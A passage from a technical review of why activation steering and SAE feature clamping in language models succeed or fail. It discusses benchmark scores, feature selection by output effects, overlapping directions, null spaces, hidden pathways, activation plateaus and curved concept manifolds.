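| ReFT-r1 | Adds a direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.543 |
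| Difference in means | Adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Adds the direction of the labelled feature | 0.165 |
| PCA | Adds the direction of greatest variation among examples of the concept | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction a classifier uses to detect the concept | 0.098 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the responses steered with SAE features got a zero on at least one of the three ratings. Some of those responses may be gibberish, and others may be fluent, helpful answers that never mention the concept. Both would score zero, so the average can't show how often SAE steering broke the model and how often it had no effect.

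The score for ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, supports the defenders of linear steering. ReFT-r1 adds a multiple of one fixed direction at every token, exactly as SAE steering does, yet it scored more than three times as high. At layer 10 of the smaller model, it almost matched LoRA (0.633 against 0.637). Adding a fixed direction can evidently work well when the direction is right. But ReFT-r1 learns its direction by running the model with the edit in place and adjusting the direction to make responses that contain the concept more likely. This training may favour directions that disrupt the later layers less, so the method's success doesn't necessarily carry over to directions from an SAE dictionary.

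The benchmark also shows that how well a direction detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Wu and colleagues also tried replacing each labelled SAE feature with whichever feature best detected the concept in their examples. The detection score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. They acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the poor result.

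### Choosing features by their effects

If detection is a poor guide, one alternative is to select features by their effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish *input features*, which track patterns in the text the model reads, from *output features*, which change what it writes. To find the words a feature promotes, they take the feature's direction alone and apply the model's final step, which converts an activation into a score for every possible next token. They keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

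A feature's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly that are also on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and push hard along the feature's direction, by 10 times the largest feature value in the current activation. They then take the listed token that the model ranks highest and compute

P = (1 − r/V)p,

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the push minus P without it.

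Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of the same two sizes of Gemma 2. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and few features anywhere scored high on both. One feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005, so a label based on the text that activates it would be accurate but nearly useless for steering. When they steered strongly with this feature, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

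Filtering features by output score raised AxBench results considerably. At layer 20 of the larger model, dropping every feature with an output score below 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546, close to LoRA's 0.602. At layer 31, the average rose from 0.387 to 0.470, compared with 0.580 for LoRA.

These gains are smaller than the two- to threefold improvement reported in the abstract, which matches a comparison with Wu and colleagues' scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues improved on their own unfiltered features by a factor of 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. The rest of the difference must come from how the two teams steered, perhaps from how they set the strength. Filtering also makes the test easier. Each AxBench concept belongs to one SAE feature, so dropping the feature drops the concept, whereas the LoRA average covers all 500 concepts. The filter identifies concepts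 that an SAE can steer, but it doesn't help with a concept whose feature fails.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether more interpretable SAEs steer better, using 90 SAEs for three models. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict, from a feature's description, which texts would activate the feature. The more interpretable SAE steered better in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. They then selected features by how much steering with each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, whatever those tokens were. This improved steering scores by about 53% over selection by output score, and among the selected features, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

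The output score was also less effective on these SAEs. Wang and colleagues report that it averaged between 0.233 and 0.292, about half of what Arad and colleagues reached. How much a selection rule helps therefore depends a good deal on the SAE.

### Better labels and separate strengths

Jørgensen and Hansen used labels that people had chosen instead of machine-written ones. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored each pair of feature and tag by its false alarms and misses, adjusting for how common the tag was. After discarding rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best pairs.

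They then clamped each feature at 20 strengths and chose the best strength for each by cross-validation over 20 instructions. At layers 17 and 32 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, features from several forums scored about as well as the LoRA reference from AxBench, but prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA scores come from other layers and concepts.

Performance fell only modestly when Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output score, which they had used to select features by their effects. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing the best detector of each concept didn't help. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list, whether or not the SAE had a good one, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best matches and ignore tags that no feature fitted.

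Prompting scores rose along with the SAE scores, which suggests that the new labels, such as "baseball", were also easier concepts for the model than Neuronpedia's. That can't explain the whole rise in SAE scores, though. Steered responses had contained the concept much less often than prompted ones with Neuronpedia's labels, and most of that gap closed with the new ones.

Setting a separate strength for each feature probably explains less than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. They write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the best strength for each concept separately. Wu and colleagues based this choice on only five instructions, so it may have been noisy.

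The defence has two further limits. The same procedure did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and some of their examples fit that description. When they amplified a feature for China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a readable guide to Beijing, which was useless as an answer and scored zero.

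### Overlapping directions

The effect of overlap between features can be calculated with linear arithmetic. If two directions of length one have a cosine of c, adding α units of the first also moves the activation αc units along the second. Suppose that a feature and ten of its neighbours all promote refusal, that each neighbour has a cosine of 0.2 to the feature, and that the later layers simply add up the amounts along all eleven directions. Pushing the activation α units along the feature then has a total effect of α(1 + 10 × 0.2) = 3α, so an isolated feature would need three times the strength to have the same effect.

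Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested this prediction on features related to refusal. For each feature, they looked for the smallest push that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between the feature's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary, which can be computed without running the model.

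Crowded features generally needed smaller pushes. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2, the rank correlation between crowding and the required push was −0.546 across the 73 features that reached the target. In the smaller Gemma 2, with a dictionary of the same size, it was −0.288 at layer 20 and −0.512 at layer 22, but negligible at layer 24. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was about −0.2. Khan and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism in the larger Gemma and found that the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of features that were hard to steer.

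This fits a linear account because it requires only that pushes along overlapping directions add up. Overlap helped steering in these experiments because many neighbours happened to serve the same behaviour, so the result doesn't show that interference makes steering fail. Neighbours that serve other behaviours should cause side effects, which Khan and colleagues left for later work. Qwen3-8B was an exception, since crowding didn't predict the required push among features that reached the target, and the features that never reached it tended to be more crowded.

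The finding is also compatible with the view that clamping pushes activations off their natural distribution. A crowded feature needs a smaller edit, which probably moves the activation less. If neighbouring features also tend to be active together in ordinary text, raising them all at once may produce a more natural activation than raising an isolated feature.

Co-activation added almost nothing to the predictions, but the measurement was too weak to test the suspicion of Templeton and colleagues that missing companion features force experimenters to use large clamps. Khan and colleagues estimated co-activation from 99 prompts, and at layer 20 of the larger Gemma, 59 of the 75 features were never active on any of them. Those features got a co-activation of zero regardless of how they behave on other prompts.

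### How well a direction fits its concept

Two studies of ordinary steering vectors look for signs, in the activations used to build a vector, that it will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, built vectors from 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, for six chat models. Each vector was the average difference μ between activations for the desired answer and for the undesired one. They compared its squared length with the spread of the activations within each group:

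SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of desired + total variance of undesired).

They defined steerability as how fast the model's preference for the desired answer grew as they increased the multiplier on μ. Across datasets and layers, the correlation between steerability and this signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Part of this correlation may arise because a longer vector moves the activations further for the same multiplier. On the persona datasets, however, the ratio generally predicted steerability better than either the vector's length or the spread alone.

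To explain the correlation, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations as sums of known directions, one of which differed between the two groups. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched the true direction. It was unrelated to the maximum overlap between directions and only weakly related to the number of active features. They conclude that steering works to the extent that a vector recovers the right direction, as defenders of linear steering would expect.

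In data like these, the close match is partly a matter of statistics. With n independent pairs of examples, random variation adds an error to μ whose expected squared length is the combined variance divided by n. If the rest of μ lies along the true direction, then approximately

cos² = 1 − 1/(n × SNR),

where cos is the cosine between μ and the true direction. With the 400 pairs they used, a ratio of 0.003 gives a cosine of 0.41, and a ratio of 0.008 gives 0.83. A low ratio can therefore mean only that the vector needs more examples.

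Real steering vectors seem to fail for other reasons too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. For most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Even so, vectors built from 250 pairs steered some behaviours well and others hardly at all.

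Braun found that steering's success depended on how well the two groups of activations separated along the steering direction. Braun measured this separation with d′, the distance between the group averages divided by the groups' typical standard deviation. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a cut halfway between the averages misplaces about 31% of activations when d′ is 1 and about 2% when it is 4. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering backfired. Steering also worked better when the activation differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions.

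A defender of linear steering can take this as a practical test for good directions. Braun instead concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple to capture many behaviours. Tests with seven styles of training prompt support Braun's conclusion. The styles produced quite different vectors, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever style was used.

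A harder problem for the linear view is that the vector made the desired answer less likely on about a third of prompts overall, and on up to half for some datasets. If the later layers computed the behaviour as a fixed linear function of the activation, adding the same vector would change the answer by the same amount on every prompt, so it couldn't help on some and hurt on others. A concept could still have a fixed direction, but the effect of moving along it must depend on the context.

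Steering too strongly probably didn't cause these failures. Adding Braun's vector once moves the average undesired activation exactly onto the average desired one, and the largest multiplier was 1.5, so the edits were small compared with clamping a feature at ten times its maximum. Both studies also measured preferences between fixed answers, so they explain why steering has a weak or inconsistent effect, but not why a strong clamp produces gibberish.

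### Better features or smaller edits?

Choosing features well clearly improves steering, but this doesn't show that off-distribution activations are harmless, because a better feature usually gets the same effect from a smaller edit. Suppose a concept appears once an activation moves 10 units along some effective direction. A feature with a cosine of 0.8 to that direction needs an edit of 12.5 units, which also moves the activation 7.5 units perpendicular to it. A feature with a cosine of 0.2 needs an edit of 50 units, which moves the activation about 49 units perpendicular to it. A defender of linear directions would call the perpendicular movement interference and a critic would call it a departure from the distribution, but both would predict that the first feature steers better.

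The AxBench comparisons can't show whether the choice of feature or the use of linear directions is at fault, because AxBench reports the best result across steering strengths and doesn't measure whether the edited activations stayed within their natural distribution. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing edits of equal size in different directions.

Arad and colleagues compute the output score under a very strong push, so a feature passes only if the later layers respond to a large edit as intended. The filter may therefore select directions in which leaving the distribution does little harm. It also favours late layers, where less computation remains for an unnatural activation to disturb. Depth doesn't fully explain why filtering helps, though, because it still helped when Arad and colleagues looked only at later layers.

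Even a good feature can only be steered up to a certain strength before the output gets worse. One feature at layer 22 promoted words for hair and had an output score of 0.81. At the best strength for this feature, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a higher strength it just repeated "hair". Wu and colleagues similarly found that responses followed instructions less well as strength rose, for every steering method they tested, including ReFT-r1.

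A model can repeat words in this way even if its internal state isn't corrupted. Near the end of a model, pushing along a direction raises the scores of the tokens it promotes, and the odds of a token grow exponentially with its score. If "hair" starts with a probability of 0.1%, raising its score by 3 relative to all other tokens takes it to 2%, raising it by 7 takes it to 52%, and raising it by 10 takes it to 96%. The push continues at every token, so the word soon crowds out everything else. A linear account can therefore explain why a model gets stuck on the concept's words, and why this happens suddenly as the strength increases. It has much more trouble explaining why strong clamps produce nonsense unrelated to the concept.

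## The view that leaving the distribution is often harmless

An activation far from every natural one can still be harmless, because it affects the model's text only through the later layers, and they may process it just as they would a natural one. They may not use the part that changed, or they may shrink the change before it reaches the output.

### Changes that later layers cannot detect

Suppose a layer multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W. The *null space* of W is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a vector to the activation has no effect on the result, because

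W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

The length of v makes no difference. If W adds two numbers, then (3, 5) and (103, −95) both give 8, even if no natural activation is near the second point.

The room for harmless changes depends on where the edit happens. Each transformer layer has a feedforward part, which expands a token's vector into a longer hidden vector and then compresses it again. If the hidden vector has 8,192 numbers and the residual stream has 2,048, the compressing matrix has a null space of at least 6,144 dimensions. The residual stream offers much less room, because a harmless change there must not affect any later layer. SAE and PCA clamps usually act on the residual stream, so null spaces alone give them little protection.

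Grant and colleagues extend the idea to functions that aren't linear. For a function ψ and a set X of activations, the *behavioural null space* is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

If ψ is everything the model computes after the edited layer, adding a vector from this set to any point in X leaves the output unchanged.

In one of their examples, two quantities, a and b, rise and fall together, and the later layers use only the sign of b. Suppose b is about 2 when a is low and about 8 when a is high. As in the problem of correlated features, setting b to 2 while a is high creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but b is still positive, so the output stays the same. However, the same shift of −6 would make b negative if b started at 2, so whether the shift is harmless depends on the starting value of b.

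Grant and colleagues also propose a practical test. It takes an edited activation, finds the nearest natural activations of the intended class, and uses PCA to fit a flat surface through them. The part of the edited activation that lies off this surface is the divergence v. The test then adds v to many other activations, and v counts as harmless if the output never changes by more than a small tolerance. The test's reliability depends on how well the surface fits the nearby activations and on which activations are tested.

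They stress that harm also depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude. In the example where W adds two numbers, moving from (3, 5) to (103, −95) is harmless to a claim about the sum, but it would invalidate a claim about how much each number contributes. Similarly, an edit can change what happens in the layers between the edit and the output without changing the model's final output. This matters to a researcher studying those layers but not to someone who only wants the output.

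### The right answer by an unnatural route

A more worrying case is an edit that produces the expected answer through a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is silent on natural activations. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit to show how this can happen. It takes four numbers and computes three hidden units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

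The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. The vector meant to turn B into A is the difference between these averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), as in an ordinary steering vector.

| Activation | Input | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
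| A, second example | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first example | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second example | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits give the expected answer, class A. The first does so through u₃, which is zero for all four natural activations, while the second does so through u₁, which a natural member of class A also uses. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would conclude that the vector had worked in the same way both times. Neither edited activation is natural, so the experimenter couldn't use distance from the distribution to tell which edit used the hidden pathway.

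Grant and colleagues point out that the edit no longer produces class A if the edited activation is first moved to the nearest mixture of class-A activations. They take this as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the distribution. In this circuit, however, the nearest mixture for both edited examples is the class average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores zero and so isn't classified as A. The correction therefore also removes the effect of the second edit, which used a natural unit, so it can't be used to distinguish the two routes.

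### Edits that misfire only in some contexts

A hidden pathway can also create a *dormant change*, which has no visible effect in some contexts but alters the answer in others. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a fourth unit to the circuit, whose value c comes from the context, and a final step that scores three classes:

- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + c − 1

The highest score wins, and A wins ties with B. In the first edited example, u₃ is 0.5 and the other two units are zero. A and B both score 0.25, and C scores c − 0.5. The answer is therefore A, as intended, unless c is above 0.75, in which case C wins.

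Without the edit, u₃ is zero and C's score is c − 1, so natural examples are classified as C only when c exceeds 1.25. (Grant and colleagues put this limit at 1, where C's score becomes positive but is not yet the highest.) In contexts where c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edit therefore produces an answer that is neither the original nor the intended one. Tests that use only values of c below 0.75 would not reveal this problem.

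For feature steering, this means a clamp can pass a test on ten everyday instructions and still fail on an eleventh. Testing more contexts lowers the risk, but nobody can test every context.

### Hidden pathways in language models

The idea that an edit can activate a dormant pathway predates this circuit. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how a single direction can combine two unrelated ones. Along the first, called *disconnected*, the activation differs between two prompts, but this has no effect on the output. Along the second, called *dormant*, the activation is the same on both prompts, but changing it could change the output. Suppose the prompts differ by 2 units along the disconnected direction. Copying the activation's value along the diagonal between the two directions from one prompt to the other moves the activation by 1 unit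 along each. The activation therefore changes along the dormant direction, where the prompts never differed, and the output changes as if the edit had found where the model stores the concept.

Makelov and colleagues found real cases of this illusion in tasks where a model completes a sentence with the right name or recalls a fact. In the name task, a direction inside one feedforward layer appeared to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream, where they also found a direction that did carry the information. That is reassuring for clamps on the residual stream, but they found the misleading direction by searching for one that changed the output, and choosing SAE features by their effect on the output is a milder form of the same search.

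There is also evidence that steering can succeed with activations quite unlike those the model uses on its own. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave two models prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They tried to restore the right answer by adding a steering vector, at one layer, to the final token of the shuffled prompt.

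For comparison, they replaced that token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the same layer and every later layer. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of this full replacement's effect.

| Edit | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
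| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At full strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. This unnatural edit produced the right answer, while the natural activation had almost no effect at the same place. This shows that an edit can work without recreating the model's natural state at that layer. Natural activations may still matter, because the information the model normally uses may be spread over several tokens or layers.

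Shih and colleagues contrast this with an edit that later layers used as intended. They trained a model to write down the state of a simple puzzle after every move, then changed the internal representation of one state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. These results are much stronger evidence about how a model works than a single correct answer, because the later layers had to compute something new from the edited value.

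Either kind of edit may work for someone who only wants Spanish output, but someone who clamps a feature to find out how the model represents Spanish needs the second kind.

### Activation plateaus

Later layers can also reduce the effect of changes that they do detect. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel rotated an early activation in GPT-2 small towards a random one while keeping its length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, when the activation had moved by about two-thirds of its own length. When they started from an artificial activation with realistic averages and correlations, the predictions began to change as soon as the rotation started.

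Heimersheim cautioned at the time that the explanation could be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on unnatural inputs. The result can also depend on how the change is measured. Giglemiani and colleagues found that predicted probabilities can stay flat and then jump even when the edit comes just before the model's final step, where no later layers remain to correct it. They therefore compared activations at the last layer, and the plateaus still appeared.

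Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found similar behaviour in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved the activation in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's and tracked the output. For unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly steady rate, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. They call the areas where the output barely changes *stable regions*. They noted that Google's Gemma models were an exception, although later work found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

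The plateaus seem to come mainly from the feedforward parts of the model. In GPT-2 Large, holding the feedforward outputs constant while the activations moved removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Each layer flattens the plateaus a little more and sharpens the boundary between them, so the model corrects an edit near its start more than the same edit near its end.

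This suggests another reason researchers have to clamp features so strongly. If a moderate clamp leaves the activation on its original plateau, the later layers will largely undo the change, and the experimenter will see almost no effect until the clamp is strong enough to push the activation past the plateau's edge. Templeton and colleagues suspected that missing companion features were responsible, but both explanations could be true.

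*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a steering vector and measured its effect layer by layer. The activation's direction gradually returned towards that of the unedited run, and the difference along the added vector shrank exponentially. The second result is better evidence of correction, because the residual stream usually gets longer from layer to layer, so an edit of constant size would change its direction less and less anyway. But a difference that shrinks along the original vector may have turned into a difference along other directions, which must happen for steering to succeed.

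### Natural activations and artificial ones

More recent work suggests that later layers pull unnatural activations towards natural ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved activations around circles of constant length and recorded what the next layers did to each point. Natural activations sat in *basins*, areas where nearby points end up closer together relative to points outside. Pairs of natural activations usually had a barrier between them, where the layers pushed points apart. Artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as natural ones tended to share one basin.

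Natural activations also generally grew slightly longer as they passed through a block of layers, while artificial ones often shrank. At the best layers, this difference alone separated the two groups almost perfectly, with scores of 0.965 to 0.997 in three models, where 0.5 is chance. After more layers, the artificial activations began to grow at about the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving the activations towards more natural regions.

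On this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin into another. Pushing only the first token of a response into the refusal basin made a chat version of Llama 3 refuse to explain why the sky is blue. In another demonstration, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama from English to Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each token so that it landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. On general web text, 6.6% of predictions were in the wrong script, compared with 8.2% at the best fixed strength. This modest improvement supports the idea that an edit can overshoot as well as fall short.

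This kind of correction protects fluency better than accuracy. A disturbed activation may settle into a natural state unrelated to the prompt or the experimenter's aim, and the model will then write fluent sentences about the wrong thing. The correction is also limited, since extreme clamps produce gibberish.

Plateaus may protect clamped activations less, since Giglemiani and colleagues found weaker plateaus around activations built from rearranged SAE features. Reconstruction error can't explain much of this weakness, because ordinary SAE reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus, so the combination of features must have mattered. Activations made from arbitrary combinations had weaker plateaus than random points with realistic averages and correlations. Matching the angles between features only brought them up to about the level of those random points.

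Giglemiani and colleagues replaced every active feature, around 21 in a typical activation, whereas a clamp changes only one and leaves the rest in their natural combination. A mild clamp may therefore keep most of the plateau. A feature clamped at ten times its maximum outweighs all the others, so their natural combination may no longer do much to preserve the plateau. The experiment covered only one layer of GPT-2 small and didn't control for which features usually occur together.

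### Do later layers respond differently to feature directions?

Most of this evidence concerns random movements, but a clamp moves an activation along a direction chosen because it is supposed to be meaningful. The theory behind plateaus predicts that later layers are more sensitive to movement along one feature than to the same amount of movement spread over several. Under superposition, feature directions overlap, so every active feature adds small false amounts of others. To compute reliably, later layers have to suppress these small amounts while still responding to features that are really present.

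Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. They took the last-token activations of 30 short web texts at layer 2 and rotated them towards a chosen direction, keeping their length constant. They measured the response as the median distance, over the 30 texts, that the activations at the second-to-last layer moved. To compare two directions, they found the largest response along each and set a threshold at half the smaller one. They defined the edge of the plateau as the angle at which the response crossed this threshold.

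They then repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two directions. Let x and y be the amounts of movement along each, in units that put the edge of the plateau at 1 for either direction alone. They fitted the edge for all the mixtures with the curve

|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1.

The exponent p measures whether the two directions are special. If p is 2, the curve is a circle, and an equal mixture reaches the edge after the same total movement as either direction alone. If p is larger, the curve bulges towards a square, and the mixture has to go further. For an equal mixture, the total movement needed is

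2^(1/2 − 1/p),

which is 1 when p is 2, about 1.05 when p is 2.3, and 1.41 when p is infinite. In the last case, later layers would respond only when one of the two directions passed its own threshold.

The exponent p matters because of superposition, where a model represents more features than it has dimensions. When p is 2, the response depends on a quadratic formula with at most one independent sensitivity per dimension, so it can't single out more features than there are dimensions. This limit doesn't apply when p is above 2.

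Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared six kinds of direction:

| Direction | How they obtained it | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| SAE | The 33 most active features of a Gemma Scope SAE | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | A search for directions that change later layers the most | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
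| Random difference | Average difference between 30 unrelated pairs of activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| PCA | Directions of greatest variation in 10,000 activations | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | Any direction with equal probability | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The random differences are the most demanding control, because they come from real activations in the same way as the contrastive directions but don't represent any concept. Their exponent p was close to 2, so the higher values for contrastive directions aren't just a result of subtracting one activation from another. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

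The contrastive result also appeared in five more models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, and with edits at layers 5, 10 and 20 of Gemma. It persisted under changes to the threshold, the measure of response and the type of text, with mean exponents always between 2.24 and 2.63. The evidence for the SAE result is much narrower, since it comes from one SAE at layer 2 of one model.

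With p at 2.3, an even mixture of two directions needs only about 5% more movement than a single direction. If the same formula held for more directions, the effect would grow, and spreading the movement evenly over 100 perpendicular directions would require about 35% more. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only pairs, so the 35% figure is an extrapolation.

They also expect the true exponent to be higher, because their directions probably match the model's features only roughly. In an artificial network whose features they knew, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. The lower range is close to the values in the language models. The artificial network was very simple, though, so its exact numbers may not carry over.

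Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus might have other explanations, such as general robustness learned in training, or a mechanism that returns activations to a curved manifold without treating features as fixed directions. In preliminary attempts to discover features by searching for a high p, they also found directions that didn't behave like features. A high p therefore suggests that later layers process a direction differently from others, but it doesn't prove that the direction represents a concept.

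### What this means for SAE and PCA clamps

These results suggest that SAE directions describe what later layers respond to better than PCA directions do. An exponent near 2 means that a PCA direction is no more special than a mixture of it with another PCA direction. It doesn't mean that PCA directions are weak, because the measurement adjusts for how sensitive the model is to each direction. PCA doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations, so clamping one PCA coordinate probably changes parts of many features at once.

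The same results weaken the claim that leaving the distribution is harmless, at least for SAE clamps. Later layers tolerate scattered changes better than changes concentrated on a feature, and an SAE clamp is about as concentrated as an edit can be. That concentration makes the clamp useful, but it also means that plateaus measured with random directions overstate how much clamping a model can tolerate.

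Error correction may still limit a clamp's side effects, up to a point. Suppose later layers suppress any feature present at less than 1 unit, and a neighbouring feature has a cosine of 0.2 to the clamped one. A clamp that adds 4 units moves the activation 0.8 units along the neighbouring feature, which the later layers suppress. A clamp that adds 20 units moves it 4 units, and the later layers respond as if the neighbouring feature were present. With thousands of overlapping features in the dictionary, a strong clamp could push many unrelated ones over their thresholds at once. This would explain why strong clamps can produce nonsense unrelated to the concept, but it is a conjecture that the experiments on pairs of directions don't test.

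The conjecture is also most plausible for edits near the start of a model, where many layers remain to suppress small errors. Researchers usually steer with SAE features from the middle or later layers, but the only measurement of p for SAE directions comes from layer 2. Fewer layers remain to correct a late clamp, though it also has fewer layers to disrupt.

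## Does the curvature of activation space cause the failures?

Clamping a feature too strongly, or clamping one that overlaps with others, can cause failures even if every concept has its own fixed direction. But some concepts don't seem to have one. Weekdays and ages, for example, have a known order, and language models tend to arrange them along a curve. Moving an activation in a straight line soon takes it off the curve, as in the earlier example of clamping one coordinate of a circle. Several papers from 2026 attribute many of the failures of linear steering to this mismatch. They provide good evidence that the curves exist, but much weaker evidence that curvature explains why strong clamps fail.

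### Concepts that lie on curves

When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What day comes five days after Sunday?", its activations fall into seven clusters, one for each day. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows the clusters arranged in a rough circle, in the order of the week. Goodfire traces the circle to the training text, where "Monday" appears with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with other days. The model's output probabilities have the same structure. When it answers Monday, it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday.

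Months form a loop too, while ages and letters of the alphabet form open curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, lists nine such concepts at layer 19 of the same model. Years form a helix, colours form a bowl with hue running around it, and places form a branching tree. The list describes age, temperature and formality as lines. "Line" probably means that the values are in order, not that the line is straight, because the curve for ages bends a great deal in another experiment on the same model.

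A curve may be an efficient way to store many values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a model counts the characters in a line of text so that it can break the line in time. The count is a single number, but the model represents it on a curve that ripples through several dimensions. On a straight line of limited length, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, while a separate dimension for every count would require too many dimensions. The rippled curve is a compromise. The paper also points out that a set of separate features can sometimes describe the same thing as a continuous curve, which is roughly what happens in an SAE.

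### How an SAE covers a curve

Bhalla and colleagues propose a more general version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation is still a sum, but each term is a point on a shape that may be curved. If every shape is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the usual hypothesis.

An SAE can reconstruct a curved shape in two ways. It can *capture* the shape with a small, fixed group of features that are active at every point and whose directions span the subspace containing the shape. Or it can *tile* the shape, using different features for different parts. In artificial data with known shapes, capture worked best when the SAE used about four features per activation. When it used many more, the reconstruction was split among redundant features.

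SAEs trained on real activations mostly tile curved shapes, with different features covering different parts. Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that reconstructing a shape took far more features than the shape has dimensions. For weekdays, individual features responded mainly to particular days. For years, some features tracked the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

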